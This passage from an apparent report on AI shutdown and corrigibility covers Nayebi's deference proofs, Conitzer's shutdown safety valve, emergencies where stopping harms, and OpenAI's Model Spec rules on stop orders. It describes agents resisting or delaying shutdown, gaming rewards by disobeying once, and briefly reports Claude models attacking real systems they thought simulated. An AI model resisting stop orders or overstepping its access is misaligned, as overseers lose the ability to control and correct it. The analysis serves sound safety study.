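The guarantee also weakens over many steps. An agent that earns points for deference at every step might disobey once if that brought it enough points later, including points for later deference. Nayebi's proof therefore needs an agent that values future points much less than present ones. Nayebi requires a point at the next step to be worth less than a third of a point now. By this report's calculation, it must be worth less than a tenth if the weights also have to stay in order. Overman and Bayati trained their gridworld agent to value a point at the next step at 0.99 of a point now. For agents that look further ahead, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards.

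### Shutdown without an order

Requiring an AI to obey stop orders protects people only if someone gives those orders. Overman and Bayati describe a passive loss of control, in which people trust an AI too much or cannot keep up with its decisions. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) adds that people may misjudge when to stop an AI, or may keep it running because it is useful.

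Conitzer discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea others had proposed. Useful work is a secondary goal, which the AI pursues only when it can't shut itself down. The developers put a shutdown button behind a barrier that an AI can pass only with abilities they would consider dangerous. If they fear unrestricted web access, for example, they can set up a website that switches the AI off on its first visit. An AI too weak to reach the button does its work, while one strong enough to be dangerous switches itself off without anyone having to notice the danger or judge whether the AI's confidence is justified.

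Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, given four assumptions. The first is that for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button. The second is that developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. The third is that this AI presses the button at once, and the fourth is that the developers then stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and warns that instead of stopping, developers might keep raising the barrier until the AI does its job.

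The design deliberately drops Benavoli and colleagues' requirement that an AI never cause its own shutdown. People might also come to depend on such an AI before it found a way to press its own shutdown button. A hospital could then lose its pharmacy AI during a night shift, although nobody had ordered it to stop.

### When the stop order is the mistake

A toddler in a self-driving car should not be able to switch it off, so defenders of the rule can limit it to people entitled to give the order. But if the AI judges who is entitled, its decision again depends on a probability, and a faulty AI might conclude that a genuine order is fake. A key or badge reader wired directly to the switch avoids this problem because it works whatever the AI concludes about the person.

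A badge does not help if an intruder threatens the pharmacist who holds it. The rule still limits what the intruder gains, because an AI that obeys every stop order can refuse other orders, such as one to release the morphine. But an intruder who only wants to shut the system down succeeds. If an attacker can send a false stop order to every hospital at once, all the copies stop together, so obedience also has a shared-error problem.

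The hardest cases are emergencies in which stopping causes harm. Suppose an AI adjusts a norepinephrine infusion that keeps up a newborn's blood pressure. If "stop" ends the infusion, the child may die. In the threshold model, an emergency like this raises the benefit of a rightful refusal. If that benefit rises from 100 points to 9,900, equal to the harm of a wrongful refusal, K falls from 99 to 1 and the threshold falls from 99% to 50%.

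Nayebi proves that neither obedience nor benefit implies the other. In one example, the overseer approves every action, so an obedient agent takes an action worth −2 when shutting down would be worth −1. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two conditions. The human must stop the AI whenever stopping looks better given what she knows, and an immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average. The second condition excludes systems that people cannot safely switch off.

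Benavoli and colleagues answer that people can make stopping safe. A pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, and other systems can enter a fail-safe state if no qualified person is available. With a good fallback, a mistaken stop order does little damage, so resisting it gains little. But someone has to build the fallback before the order comes. An AI that resists because it sees an emergency may also be wrong about the emergency.

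### May an AI decline but not resist?

A common compromise lets an AI decline an order to act but not resist an order to stop. The distinction is clear when people can finish the job without the AI. For example, if it declines to prepare a syringe, the pharmacist can fill it by hand.

The words "decline" and "resist" can be misleading, though, because an AI can keep a lock in place just by declining to lift it. A better test is whether people can still get the result another way. By that test, the same refusal can become more powerful even if the AI's permissions don't change. If the hospital closes its manual dispensary, nobody can prepare a dose that the AI declines to prepare, so declining now blocks the dose. Timing also matters, because an AI that declines before it starts leaves the pharmacist free to act, while one that stops halfway may already have used the last vial.

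Stopping midway through a task is the least clear case. Suppose a robot is lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair when a nurse says "stop". If it lets go, the patient falls, and if it freezes, she is left hanging in the air. Lowering her back onto the bed takes another ten seconds of movement, which, taken literally, disobeys the order.

People can settle much of this in advance by deciding what "stop" means at each stage. For the robot, it could mean lowering the patient to the nearest surface. For the infusion, it could mean that the AI gives up control while the pump keeps running at its last rate. The AI then obeys the stop order as people defined it earlier. The robot must still judge when the patient is safe, and a faulty one could keep finding that they are not. A time limit and a separate power switch would limit how long it could delay stopping.

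Questioning a stop order can also turn into resistance. If an AI answers "stop" with "Are you sure?" and carries on until it gets a reply, it has delayed the stop. It should stop first and make its case afterwards, unless people have agreed otherwise.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives models both room to disagree and a duty to stop. A model must refuse some harmful requests whoever makes them. Otherwise, it may politely push back but should respect the user's final decision. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should ask before doing anything that could have serious consequences. These details come from the October 2025 edition; OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a December revision with principles for users aged 13 to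 17.

The document also bars models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals. A model working on its own must have an agreed scope with a shutdown timer, and it stops when the time runs out unless someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must respect requests to stop. Before an irreversible step, the model should prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by making backups and recording how to undo its work, so that stopping midway does less harm.

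OpenAI's highest-ranking rules are mostly prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction. A model can usually comply with a prohibition by doing nothing, so a stop order will rarely conflict with these rules. A duty to prevent harm would conflict much more often.

Some of the wording still leaves room for judgement. A model may consider self-preservation only when doing so is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. It may also treat an instruction as inapplicable if it suspects a mistake. If it could treat a stop order this way, the question of how sure it must be would return.

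Another rule requires models to act as if their actions have real effects, even if they are probably in a test. This prevents a model from relying on its own confidence, as Claude models did when they attacked real systems they took to be simulated. But the rule has an exception for explicit instructions to the contrary, which might have applied to those models because their instructions described a simulation.

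OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for obedience that does not depend on the AI's accuracy. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. It adds that these questions often have no answer that everyone accepts. This disagreement is also a problem for calibration, because people can check an AI's confidence only against outcomes they agree on.

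OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind the rules, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or fail to carry over to new situations. Even if developers tell an AI to obey every stop order, it might not, so a hospital needs a switch that works even if the AI doesn't obey.
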